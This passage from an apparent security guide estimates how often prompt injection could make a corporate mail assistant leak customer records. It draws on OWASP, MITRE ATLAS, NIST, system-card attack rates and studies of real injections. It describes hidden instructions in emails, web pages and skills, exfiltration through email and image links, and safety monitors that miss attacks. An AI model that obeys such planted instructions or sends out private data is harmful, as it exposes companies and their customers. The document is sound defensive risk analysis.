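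It is also possible that few criminals use prompt injection yet, because ordinary phishing still works. Some real attacks have probably happened, since the security company Trellix reports that attackers are using emails and documents to hijack OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. But Trellix sells protection against such attacks, and a report that attackers are targeting a product doesn't show how often they try or succeed.

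A team using the incident data needs to know which explanation it relies on, because the explanations have different consequences for the mail assistant.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Consequence for the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defense effect | Companies with weak defenses suffer many more incidents | Its risk is well above what the records suggest, because it has few defenses |
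| Under-reporting | Confidential surveys or insurance claims reveal many unpublished cases | Its risk is above what the records suggest, whatever its defenses |
| Misclassification | Sorting the same records by cause moves many into prompt injection | Records filed under other categories are relevant to the estimate |
| Few real attacks | Mail filters find few hidden instructions | Its risk is low for now, but could rise quickly if criminals change their methods |

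Misclassification could explain both the low count for prompt injection and the high count for misinformation, without any assumption about how much companies spend. It would also be the easiest explanation to check, because the project could allow two labels per record, one for the cause and one for the harm. Still, all four explanations may be partly true, and the public count alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

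Even if all 6,639 known failures were perfectly classified by category, nobody could use the counts to calculate the chance of failure per system per year, because the records don't include how many systems were exposed or for how long. If the use of language models doubled and each system became somewhat safer, the count might still rise.

### What a team can use from OWASP

The OWASP list is good for checking a threat model for gaps. In the comparison described earlier, three methods for generative AI all missed excessive agency, which has since risen to third on the list. A team could catch this omission in a few minutes by reading OWASP's headings.

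The misinformation gap also matters because agents act on their wrong answers. The mail assistant could make up a refund policy, then promise it to a customer or make a false entry in a record. Practitioners who vote with chatbots in mind may underrate this risk. The incident data don't measure it either, because a repository of AI harms may consist largely of cases where a chatbot gave a member of the public bad advice.

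Teams should leave the OWASP rank out of the estimate because it blends votes with incidents and covers all kinds of applications, from customer chatbots to coding tools. The vote measures respondents' fears, as the surveys of executives do, though its respondents are better informed. Some participants also have a commercial interest in the result. Security vendors sponsor the project, as OWASP's September announcement (2026) shows, and the list's founder works for one. These ties are a reason to keep asking for evidence, though they don't show that the vote was biased.

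OWASP's advice to assume that the model will be fooled is a sensible design rule because it encourages a team to limit what a fooled assistant could reach. But if the team also estimates a 100% chance that the model obeys every hostile email, it makes the mistake that Nichols and Zeckhauser described by putting caution into the estimate instead of the decision.

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. While the LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application, the agentic list treats it as an actor that uses tools, keeps memory between sessions and affects other systems. The agentic list also includes an entry for "rogue agents". OWASP considers neither list complete alone. A team assessing the mail assistant needs both, because the assistant writes text for employees and also sends mail and edits records. An appendix to the 2026 LLM list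 maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including the agentic list, MITRE ATLAS, two NIST documents and OWASP's severity score, AIVSS. This saves work for a team that reports against several frameworks, but repeated mentions of a threat across them don't count as separate pieces of evidence that it is likely.

### How ATLAS describes an attack

MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centers for the US government. Its ATLAS catalog describes how attackers target AI systems, in more detail than OWASP's ten headings. In ATLAS, a tactic is what the attacker wants at one stage of an attack, such as getting in or getting data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The catalog also includes case studies, which break down real or staged attacks into the techniques used, and mitigations, which are measures against those techniques.

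For the injected email, a team might pick out three ATLAS techniques. The attacker takes control through indirect prompt injection, collects data from the services connected to the assistant, and gets the data out through one of the assistant's own tools, in this case email. ATLAS contributes to an estimate by giving the team the steps it needs to count or test, and the team can also see where a control would break the sequence.

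Companies that face attacks on their AI systems help write the MITRE ATLAS catalog. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project that began in 2024 and credits 16 contributors, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens. The project helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. It also moved ATLAS to monthly releases and produced playbooks for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots. These playbooks may be more useful for estimating threats than the catalog, because a team that runs one gets a result for its own system.

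The ATLAS catalog is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in the September 2025 version. The May 2026 data file (MITRE, 2026) has 16 tactics and 101 techniques. The training company EC-Council gives a later count of 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations, but its technique count probably includes sub-techniques.

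An increase from 66 techniques to 101 in eight months means that contributors described more ways to attack, not that attacks became 50% more common. Within the catalog, a tactic with twenty techniques may likewise just have attracted more researchers than a tactic with five.

ATLAS also covers only attackers. It helps with the injected email and partly with an employee who sets out to steal the customer list, but it doesn't cover a contract sent to the wrong person by mistake.

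### Why the maturity grade is not a likelihood

Since September 2025, MITRE has graded the evidence behind each technique. The grade, called technique maturity, has three levels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in an exercise or demonstration against a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

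The grades show whether an attack can happen. Suppose 10,000 companies run assistants like the one in the example. A technique counts as realized whether it succeeded against one of those companies last year or 1,000 of them, but the average company's chance of being hit was 0.01% in the first case and 10% in the second.

The grade also does not follow changes in likelihood. "Realized" means that an attacker has used the technique at some point, so the label still applies after suppliers have fixed the weakness and attackers have stopped using the technique. Because the grade depends on disclosure, as OWASP's incident count does, a technique may also remain "demonstrated" while criminals use it every week, if no victim has published an account.

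The grade is still somewhat informative. Attackers copy methods that have worked, so a realized technique is, other things being equal, more likely to turn up than one that has worked only in a laboratory. A team can reasonably test realized techniques first, and Cunningham and Dotter present the grade as an aid to this kind of prioritizing. A realized grade is also a good reason to reject an estimate of zero, but the team can't use it to choose between 1% and 30%.

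### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE itself has blurred this distinction. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published a rapid investigation of OpenClaw, which can act across a user's computer and accounts without constant supervision. The investigation covers four cases from a period of ten days:

- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the public internet, got at stored credentials and took full control of the software container an agent ran in.
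- Researchers planted hidden instructions in an add-on, or "skill", and shared it on a public registry. They also exploited flaws in the registry to make it look trustworthy. MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
- A researcher showed that a single click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's machine.
- Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page. The agent ran the attacker's code, which planted lasting instructions and let the attacker send new commands from a remote server.

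Researchers found or staged all four, and none of the descriptions involves a criminal attacking a victim. MITRE still proposes to identify "the most likely vulnerabilities" from the techniques that appear most often, and to use attack maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood". Sundar (2026) repeats the idea in the title *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*.

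If a technique appears in several of these cases, several researchers chose it. Researchers have good reasons to prefer new and dramatic attacks, whereas criminals tend to prefer cheap and profitable ones. The two groups will sometimes choose the same method, but four cases can't show how often. Recurring techniques can show where one control would block several known attacks, which Sundar calls a chokepoint. That finding is useful and doesn't depend on how likely the attacks are.

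The claim became stronger as others repeated it. MITRE described the techniques as fairly mature because people had "demonstrated or realized" them elsewhere. Adversa AI, which sells AI security services, quotes that phrase, adds the exposed control panels and the 4,000 downloads, and concludes that "These attacks are happening now." But an exposed control panel only makes an attack possible, and the downloads came from the researchers' own demonstration. Some attacks on OpenClaw may well have been under way, as Trellix reports.

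The systems also differ. OpenClaw can run commands, open web pages and install skills from strangers. The mail assistant can do none of these, so three of the four cases have little bearing on it. The HiddenLayer case is partly relevant because email could deliver hidden instructions as easily as a web page, but this assistant has no tool for running the attacker's code.

MITRE's grades for OpenClaw also show why a team can't combine them. Prompt injection has the grade "demonstrated", and exfiltration through an agent's tool has the higher grade, "realized". The injected email needs both techniques to succeed. Each grade describes the evidence for one technique, in whatever system it appeared, so the two grades don't give the chance that one attacker will complete both steps against the mail assistant.

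### NIST's documents and their status

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes guidance that many companies also follow. Its recent pages use "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" because an executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to make the change. The new terms cover the same systems, including ordinary language models, and NIST has not changed the text of earlier documents.

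Several of the documents that matter most to the mail assistant are still unfinished.

| Document | What it offers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | A process for managing AI risks | Published January 2023; NIST is revising it |
| Generative AI profile (AI 600-1) | Risks specific to generative AI, with suggested actions | Published July 2024 |
| Adversarial machine learning taxonomy | Standard names for attacks and mitigations | Published March 2025; new draft open for comment until December 18, 2026 |
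| SP 800-53 control overlays for AI | Sets of security controls for particular uses of AI | In development; only an outline for predictive AI so far |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | NIST's general cybersecurity framework applied to AI | Draft; NIST is reviewing comments |

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (*AI RMF 1.0*), written through public drafts, comments and workshops, is the broadest of these. It divides the work into four functions. "Govern" sets up responsibilities and policies, "map" describes the system and its context, "measure" assesses the risks, and "manage" deals with them. The framework is voluntary, and because it is meant for any sector and use, it can't contain figures for an email assistant. NIST describes the accompanying playbook of suggested actions as "neither a checklist nor set of steps" to follow in full.

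The generative AI profile applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the profile helps organizations identify risks unique to these systems and proposes actions that fit their goals and priorities. A team can use it to find threats to add or controls to consider, but the company still has to set its own priorities.

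The taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), deals most directly with threats because it classifies attacks on AI systems. According to an OECD summary, it sorts them partly by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Its categories include indirect prompt injection and the security of agents, and it discusses the limits of each mitigation. The draft that NIST (2026) announced on November 9 concentrates on attacks against agents.

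An estimator can use NIST's taxonomy to describe an attacker precisely, though it doesn't include a count of attackers. "Someone who can send email to staff but can't see the assistant's replies" is a better basis for a likelihood than "a hacker", which could also mean someone able to tamper with the model's training data, and far fewer people can do that. NIST intends the taxonomy to provide a common language, which also lets two teams check that their estimates refer to the same attack.

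The control overlays would be the most practical help. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalog of security and privacy controls, and an overlay selects and adapts controls for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists five planned uses: generative assistants, predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast), single agents, groups of agents, and controls for AI developers. The mail assistant falls under both generative assistants and single agents. NIST had hoped to release a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. By October 2026, its project page had only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI.

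The Cyber AI Profile has also taken longer than planned. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that a NIST manager expected it in summer 2026, but in November NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST's control overlay for agents doesn't exist yet, so a supplier's claim in late 2026 that a product meets it can't be correct.

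### What NIST leaves to the user

NIST advises companies to assess likelihood and impact but leaves them to supply the numbers. This is reasonable, because a figure that suited both a hospital and a games studio would be too vague to help either. NIST has some measurements from its tests of agent hijacking, but they apply only to the agents and attacks it tested.

Completing the process is not evidence that risk is low. The mail assistant's team could appoint an owner, diagram the system, hold a workshop, record a 2% annual chance of a major leak and write a plan for dealing with it. The team would then have something to show under each of the four functions, and it would have just as much if it had recorded 40%. An auditor can confirm that the team made an estimate without learning whether the estimate is good.

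Some of NIST's work can still make an estimate more precise by defining what to count. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or safeguards, without direction from the operator or an attacker. The document is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them.

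Under this definition, a leak that the assistant began on its own might be a control incident, but a leak caused by an injected email is not, because an attacker directed it. The company's log would look nearly the same in both cases, with the service account sending customer records to an outside address. To tell them apart, the team would have to keep the text the assistant read before it acted. Without that text, the team can't count the two kinds of event separately, and a year of records won't improve its estimate of either.

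### One injected email through all three

Suppose the mail assistant's team starts with the threat it fears most, an email with injected instructions that get the assistant to send customer records to a stranger.

OWASP's list confirms that the threat belongs in the model. The team should enter it as one event, even though it falls under at least three of the ten categories. OWASP's advice is also a reason to examine the service account, because an assistant that has been tricked can leak only the data it has access to.

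ATLAS then supplies the sequence of injection, collection and exfiltration through a tool. Its grades show that injection has already been demonstrated, and that the threat model should include the other two steps if injection can occur. MITRE's mitigations for OpenClaw also suggest where to intervene, and include a human check on the agent's actions, limits on using tools after the agent has read untrusted text, and permissions that cover a single user. A human check on outgoing mail would stop the attack at its last step if the reviewer reads the message. Permissions limited to one user would protect the other 1,999 mailboxes, but not the customer records if every employee may look them up.

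NIST gives the team a more exact description of the attacker, who can send email but has no account at the company and no access to the model. Its risk management framework also requires the team to name an owner for the risk and record how it reached its estimate. Once NIST publishes its overlays for assistants and agents, they should help the team check its controls.

After all this the team has a clear account of the attack, a list of possible controls and no likelihood. It still doesn't know:

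- how many emails with hidden instructions reach the 2,000 mailboxes in a year;
- what share of those the assistant opens in the course of its work;
- how often the model follows the instructions when it does;
- how often customer records then leave the company;
- how many records leave each time, and what that costs;
- how much each control would change any of these figures;
- how far successes cluster.

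Multiplying the first four figures gives the expected number of leaks a year. If the team's estimate of each could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be up to 81 times too high or too low (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). The team can use the assistant's activity log to narrow the second figure, and can measure the third by sending the assistant hostile emails.

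## Estimating how often prompt injection will succeed

For an injected email to leak customer records, the mail assistant has to read it and start doing what it says, and the controls that come after the model have to fail. The team can estimate these steps separately and multiply them:

```
leaks a year = n × m × c
```

Here n is the number of attempts that reach the model each year, m is the chance that one attempt makes the model begin the attacker's action, and c is the chance that later controls fail to stop that action. A hostile email counts toward n only if the assistant reads it, which excludes mail that a spam filter removes or that nobody asks the assistant to open.

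Suppose the assistant reads 40 hostile emails a year and acts on 2% of them. In the first design, nobody approves its messages, so the only later control is the company's ordinary outgoing-mail filter, which looks for bulk personal data. If this filter misses 25% of the messages the attacker wants sent, the estimate is 40 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.2 leaks a year, or one every five years on average.

Managers may prefer to hear the chance of at least one leak in a year. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of causing a leak, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the mail assistant, p is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005 and n is 40, which gives 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%. This is slightly less than the expected 0.2 leaks a year because some years would have more than one leak.

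If the formula leaves out the filter, it gives a 55% chance (1 − 0.98^40) that the model obeys at least one hostile email in a year. The assistant would then try to send customer records to a stranger. The filter would usually stop it, and the team would find out about the attempt only if someone read the filter's log.

### Attempts that succeed or fail together

Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker can send the same text to dozens of employees, and the same model will read every copy. This dependence doesn't change the average of 0.2 leaks a year, but it can greatly change the chance of at least one leak.

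In the extreme case, all 40 emails are copies of one message. Its wording has a 2% chance of working on this model, and if it works once, it works every time. The outgoing filter might evaluate each resulting message independently, or it might block all of them or none.

| Relation between the 40 attempts | Chance of any leak in a year | Leaks in a year that has any | Average leaks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
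| Independent | 18% | About 1 | 0.2 |
| Identical emails, filter judges each message separately | 2% | About 10 | 0.2 |
| Identical emails, filter treats all messages alike | 0.5% | 40 | 0.2 |

Someone would probably notice before the fortieth leak, and most real cases fall between these extremes. But a register that lists only "0.2 a year" could describe any of the three rows, which require different preparations.

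Attackers reuse wording, at least on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed injections on web pages and in the data that servers send with them. 54 templates accounted for 95% of these injections.

### How many attempts to expect

Only 13 of those 15,387 web injections tried to extract secrets or a system's instructions. In the part of the study that measured how common injections are, which covered 1.2 billion web addresses, the sites' own operators had written about 80% of them, usually to confuse, turn away or identify crawlers that copy web pages in bulk. The mail assistant can't browse the web, so it would process such text only if somebody emailed the text or saved it in a shared document.

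In April 2026, Google described a similar search of a public web archive, which found pranks, attempts to get promoted in AI search results, requests for AI readers to stay away, and a few crude attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google takes this as a sign of growing interest and expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

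The 32% rise is a reason to revisit the estimate of n, but it isn't enough to calculate a new one. Google published no count with the percentage, and a rise from 25 pages to 33 would also be 32%. If attempts on the mail assistant grew at the same rate, 40 would become 53 and the estimated number of leaks would rise from 0.2 to 0.26 a year. The uncertainty in the original 40 is far larger than that increase. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's findings with the security company Forcepoint's. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint suspected organized tooling because the same templates appeared on several domains.

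GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code, is a closer match for the mail assistant because many projects there run agents that read messages from strangers and hold passwords or access tokens. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues, proposed changes and comments for hidden text addressed to AI. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Of these, 24 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and 19 tried to steal an agent's secrets. Attackers favored famous targets, with 19 of the 43 attacks in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

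This rate allows a rough check on the mail assistant, which handles about 5 million requests a year. If each request required reading one outside message, and hostile messages were as rare as on GitHub, the assistant would encounter one or two attempts a year. At ten messages per request, it would encounter about 15. An obscure company might see fewer, and a large bank more. The GitHub count excludes instructions that attackers did not hide.

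Evidence about email comes mainly from companies that sell email security. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, report that almost all the injections their company, Sublime Security, sees are aimed at AI security scanners. The attacker wants the scanner to let through a phishing message meant to deceive a person. Such a message may well reach the mail assistant, but it doesn't ask for customer records, so it shouldn't count toward n for this threat.

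Automated searches of email can also greatly overcount prompt injection attempts. Microsoft (2026) searched for invisible characters that can hide instructions from human readers. The search flagged about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. Researchers examined a sample and found no instructions to AI. The senders had used the characters to break up words such as "funding" so that spam filters wouldn't recognize them. A team that counted every flagged message as an attempt would have mistaken ordinary phishing for a sixtyfold increase in prompt injection attempts in one day.

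Injection is far more common where the writer has something to gain and expects a machine to read the text. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) examined 196,682 real resumes, and Nakibly and Babo report that it found injections in about 1% of them. That is more than 30,000 times the rate of attacks on GitHub. If the company's recruiters use the mail assistant to summarize applications, it may read several injected resumes a year. Applicants write these injections to get an interview, so the threat model should list the risk to hiring decisions separately.

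On this evidence, 40 attempts a year at customer records looks high for an ordinary company in late 2026. It could still be reasonable, because two attackers who each wrote to 20 employees would account for all 40. Researchers also can't search most companies' private mail, and the count of public incidents could be low for several reasons besides a lack of attacks. A range of 10 to 200 is defensible if the team records why it chose those limits.

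The team could narrow the range by searching its own mail, using software to screen everything the assistant reads and a person to check what it flags. A random sample wouldn't help much, because if 40 hostile messages were mixed in with 5 million others, a 1% sample would contain none of them about two thirds of the time. The manual check is necessary because most of the flagged items may be false alarms. Nakibly and Babo's classifier labeled 1,019 items as attacks after they had removed text that came from project templates, and manual review confirmed only 32.

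### How often current models give in

Developers now publish some relevant test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A single percentage from a card can mislead unless the reader also knows what the model was doing and how many tries the attacker had. The news site VentureBeat reports results from the February 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Applied (2026) summarizes the June card for Claude Fable 5, which also includes a figure for the earlier Opus 4.8. Those figures are for adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the system under test.

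| Reported by | Model and task | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| VentureBeat | Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| VentureBeat | Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% |
| VentureBeat | The same, with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Digital Applied | Opus 4.8, coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
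| Digital Applied | Fable 5, coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

The results for Opus 4.6 alone range from 0% to 78.6%. The mail assistant neither writes code nor clicks through a graphical interface, so no row in the table measures it. The coding results suggest that a low single-digit success rate is achievable, but the interface results show that a company can't assume it.

The 0.41% attack success rate for Fable 5 could be the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded, or the share of individual attempts that succeeded. In the first case, a persistent attacker succeeded in about one scenario in 244. In the second, an attacker who made 200 attempts would succeed in 56% of scenarios, if the attempts were independent. Before using a figure like this in its estimate, a team should find out whether the developer counted scenarios or attempts.

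Careful readers can form different impressions of the same system card. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, which it released alongside Fable 5, had the best result yet on an injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic reported this quietly under a reassuring headline. Both can be right, because whether Mythos 5 improved depends on the test and the model used for comparison. Anthropic's own summary puts it between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests.

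Independent tests can also produce much higher rates. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a benchmark of tasks from 14 fields, with attacks generated by an automated red team (software that plays the attacker). Without the paper's own defense, the attacks succeeded 38.7% of the time on average. The test used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced.

NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. At least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 models. This is consistent with a low success rate, because each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average. Even if only one attempt in 6,000 succeeded, a model facing that many would almost certainly be hijacked at least once. The contest is better evidence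 that models differ in resistance, since some were hijacked much more often than others, and the more capable models weren't always more resistant.

Prompt injections that people have actually planted tend to work less often than those written for a contest. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages containing a selection of the injections they had found. Small open models followed the injected instruction in 4.2% of runs, and the closed commercial models in 0.6%. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 GitHub attacks against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Companies often choose small models to save money, so the team should check which model its supplier uses for routine requests.

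For the mail assistant, 2% is a reasonable starting point if most of the hostile mail is crude and the model is large and recent. The limits of 0.5% and 10% allow for considerable error in both assumptions. They would not cover a year in which most attempts came from attackers as skilled as the better red teams.

### Why a benchmark rate does not transfer directly

In January 2025, NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported tests of agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack in a public benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from the US and UK governments then designed new attacks for the same model, and the best of those succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the red teamers hadn't used for practice. The 11% measured the model's resistance to published attacks, which its developer had been free to study.

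Those percentages no longer describe any model a company would choose, but the problem with fixed attacks remains. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested several models on an email-summary task that resembles the mail assistant's work. Against the older GPT-4.1, one attack succeeded about 2% of the time and another 68%. A team that tested only the first attack would have arrived at the worked example's 2%, which could have been too low by a factor of 34.

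The team has to match the success rate to the attackers it expects. Multiplying a count of crude web injections by a red team's success rate greatly overestimates leaks, and multiplying the number of skilled attackers by the success rate of crude text underestimates them. Suppose 38 of the mail assistant's 40 attempts are crude and never work, while two are skilled and each have a 40% chance. The average success rate is still 2%, and the chance that the model obeys at least one is 64%. But a filter that removed all the crude emails would cut the number of attempts by 95% without preventing any leaks.

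Repeated tries raise the success rate, but by less than the independence formula predicts. If each try against Opus 4.6's graphical interface had been independent, a success rate of 17.8% would have grown to 79% after eight tries. The real attacks took 200 tries to reach that rate. NIST found the same pattern when it attempted five malicious tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, about as much as it would have after two independent tries. Further tries often repeat the same result because some attacks work almost every time and others almost never do.

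An attacker doesn't have to make those tries against the company's own assistant. The mail assistant runs on a model that other customers can also rent, so an attacker could practice in private and then send the company one email. The company would count one attempt, but its chance of success would be closer to the rate for many tries than to the rate for one. The attacker wouldn't know exactly how the company had set up its assistant, but that may be only a partial obstacle. Attacks that NIST's red team developed in a simulated office workspace also worked in simulated travel, banking and chat settings.

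Some families of attacks in the competition worked across many models and situations, perhaps because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true. A company that runs two assistants on different models therefore can't treat their failures as independent.

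The rate also depends on what the attacker wants and how the software presents the text. In NIST's tests, some malicious tasks succeeded much more often than the 57% average, while stealing a large amount of data succeeded less often. A test that counts following any injected instruction as a success, even one to send a harmless email, may overstate the danger to customer records. Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed 3.9% of injections in web pages given as plain text, but 1.1% when the pages included their formatting code. The code may reveal that an instruction was hidden. The rate also fell because some models couldn't process the longer input. Still, the difference is a good reason to test the mail assistant with email in the form it normally receives.

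Even a small test of the company's own system is more useful than any published figure. If 4 of 200 hostile test emails succeeded, the estimated success rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 5%. If none succeeded, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. These limits assume that the 200 attacks are all different. If they were variations on four ideas, the sample size would effectively be closer to four than to 200.

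The result also goes out of date quickly, because suppliers replace their models and attackers change their methods. Anthropic published the system card for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and the one for Fable 5 in June. By November it had published several more, including the card for the 5.2 models that Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The team should record which model version it tested and repeat the test when the supplier replaces the model.

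### How often later controls fail

There is less published evidence for c than for m because c depends on the controls each company has put around its model. Du and colleagues measured one such control, a monitor that compares each action an agent proposes with what the user asked for. If an employee asks the agent to reply to one customer, the monitor can block a message to anyone else. On the hardest benchmark, the monitor reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%, so about 43% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked still succeeded. On three other benchmarks, it reduced the rate to 1.4% or less. Most of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes AI agents, and they were testing their own design.

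The safeguards on Opus 4.6's graphical interface did less against a persistent attacker. After 200 attempts, they reduced the success rate only from 78.6% to 57.1%, leaving 73% of the successes. That is above the mail assistant's range of 10% to 50% for c. The comparison isn't exact, since a safeguard that stops most single attempts will look weak after 200 of them, but it suggests that 50% may be too low an upper limit if attackers can keep trying.

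A team can easily count the same control twice. In Nakibly and Babo's replays, no attack succeeded once the researchers removed the hidden comments from the text. This control works before the model reads the text, so its effect belongs in n. A team that lowers both n and c because it removes hidden text will underestimate the risk.

Adding controls also helps less than multiplying their miss rates suggests if they tend to miss the same attacks. Two filters that each miss 25% of attacks would together miss about 6% if their errors were independent, but if both looked for the same signs, they might still let 25% through. The emails that get past the model may also come from more skilled attackers, who are more likely to get past a filter. To measure c, the team should test the filter with the messages the assistant produces when an attack works, rather than with random examples of customer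 data.

### What a range from 0.005 to 10 means for a decision

The ranges for the three factors produce a very wide range of results.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year that reach the model | 10 | 40 | 200 |
| Chance that one attempt makes the model begin the action | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| Chance that later controls fail | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Leaks a year | 0.005 | 0.2 | 10 |
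| Chance of at least one leak in a year, if attempts are independent | 0.5% | 18% | Over 99.9% |

The low estimate is 0.005 leaks a year, or one in 200 years, and the high estimate is 10 a year. Either would require all three factors to be at the same end of their ranges. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are unrelated, the 90% range for the result is about 0.02 to 2 leaks a year. This assumes that each estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor. The midpoint between 0.005 and 10 is about 5, which is 25 times the central estimate, so the team should not use it.

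Even a very wide range can be good enough for some decisions. Suppose a control would prevent four out of five leaks. It would prevent one leak every 250 years at the low end of the full range, and eight a year at the high end. If the control takes an afternoon to set up and nobody notices it afterwards, the company should probably adopt it without refining the estimate. If it interrupts 2,000 people every day, the company needs to know roughly where in the range its leak rate falls and how much a leak would cost.

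The team can then use the decision to work out what it needs to measure. Suppose the company would accept the interruptions if it expected more than one leak in 20 years, or 0.05 a year. With 40 attempts a year and a 25% chance that the filter fails, the estimate exceeds 0.05 when the model obeys more than 0.5% of hostile emails. About 600 varied test emails without a single success would put the rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence, provided the tests were as good as the real attacks. A few successes early in the test would suggest that the rate is above 0.5%, and the team could stop testing and start on the control.

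## Estimating the damage from data exfiltration and agent misuse

The mail assistant's team can't decide how much to spend on prevention from an estimate of 0.2 leaks a year alone, because a leak of one customer's address and a leak of the whole customer list each count as one leak. The team also has to estimate what a leak would cost, which depends on how much data the assistant can reach, how much of it an actual leak would expose, and what the company would then have to pay for.

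### Measuring the blast radius

The blast radius limits how much damage a single event can do. To measure it, the team lists what the AI system's service account can read, change and send, and marks which of those actions the company couldn't undo. The team should work from the account's actual permissions, because design documents leave out access that somebody granted by accident.

| Ability | What the account covers | Can the company undo the harm? |
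|---|---|---|
| Read | 2,000 mailboxes with attachments, shared documents, customer records | Not once the data has left the company |
| Change | Customer records | Yes, if it keeps earlier versions that the assistant can't alter |
| Send | Email to any address | Not once an outside server has accepted the message |

Most real events would involve much less than the whole customer list. The amount depends on how fast data can leave and how soon someone notices. Suppose the company limited the assistant to 50 outside messages an hour, and staff would notice and stop a flood of mail within eight hours. A leak of one customer's record per message would then expose about 400 records. The limit would reduce the loss but not the chance that an attack succeeds. It would do little if one attachment could hold the whole list, so the team would have to limit attachments too.

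The team then traces each route by which data could leave, starting with the arrows in its data flow diagram:

- outgoing email, including replies to strangers who wrote first;
- answers to staff, which may contain data the employee isn't entitled to see, or a link or image whose web address carries data to an outside server;
- edits to customer records, if customers or partners can view them;
- the activity log, which may copy private text to a place that more people can open;
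- prompts to the supplier's model, which contain whatever the assistant has just read.

Answers shown to staff can leak data outside the company. If the program that displays an answer loads images automatically, the data can leave through the employee's browser without passing the outgoing-mail filter. This route is easy to overlook because the answers seem to stay inside the company. The 25% miss rate in the leak estimate applies only to email, so the team has to close the image route or estimate it separately.

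Agents can also leak data in ways nobody planned, without an attacker tricking them. For example, *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that coding agents had put more than 13,000 screenshots in public code repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features.

For each route, the team should also note which log would record a leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature with access to a Gmail account. The attack sent the stolen data out from the service's own servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' browsers and computers might not have detected the leak.

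### Willison's three conditions

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a quick test of whether an outsider could steal data through an agent. An agent is dangerous if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The mail assistant meets all three conditions through email alone, because the mailboxes hold private data, strangers can write to them, and the assistant can send mail out.

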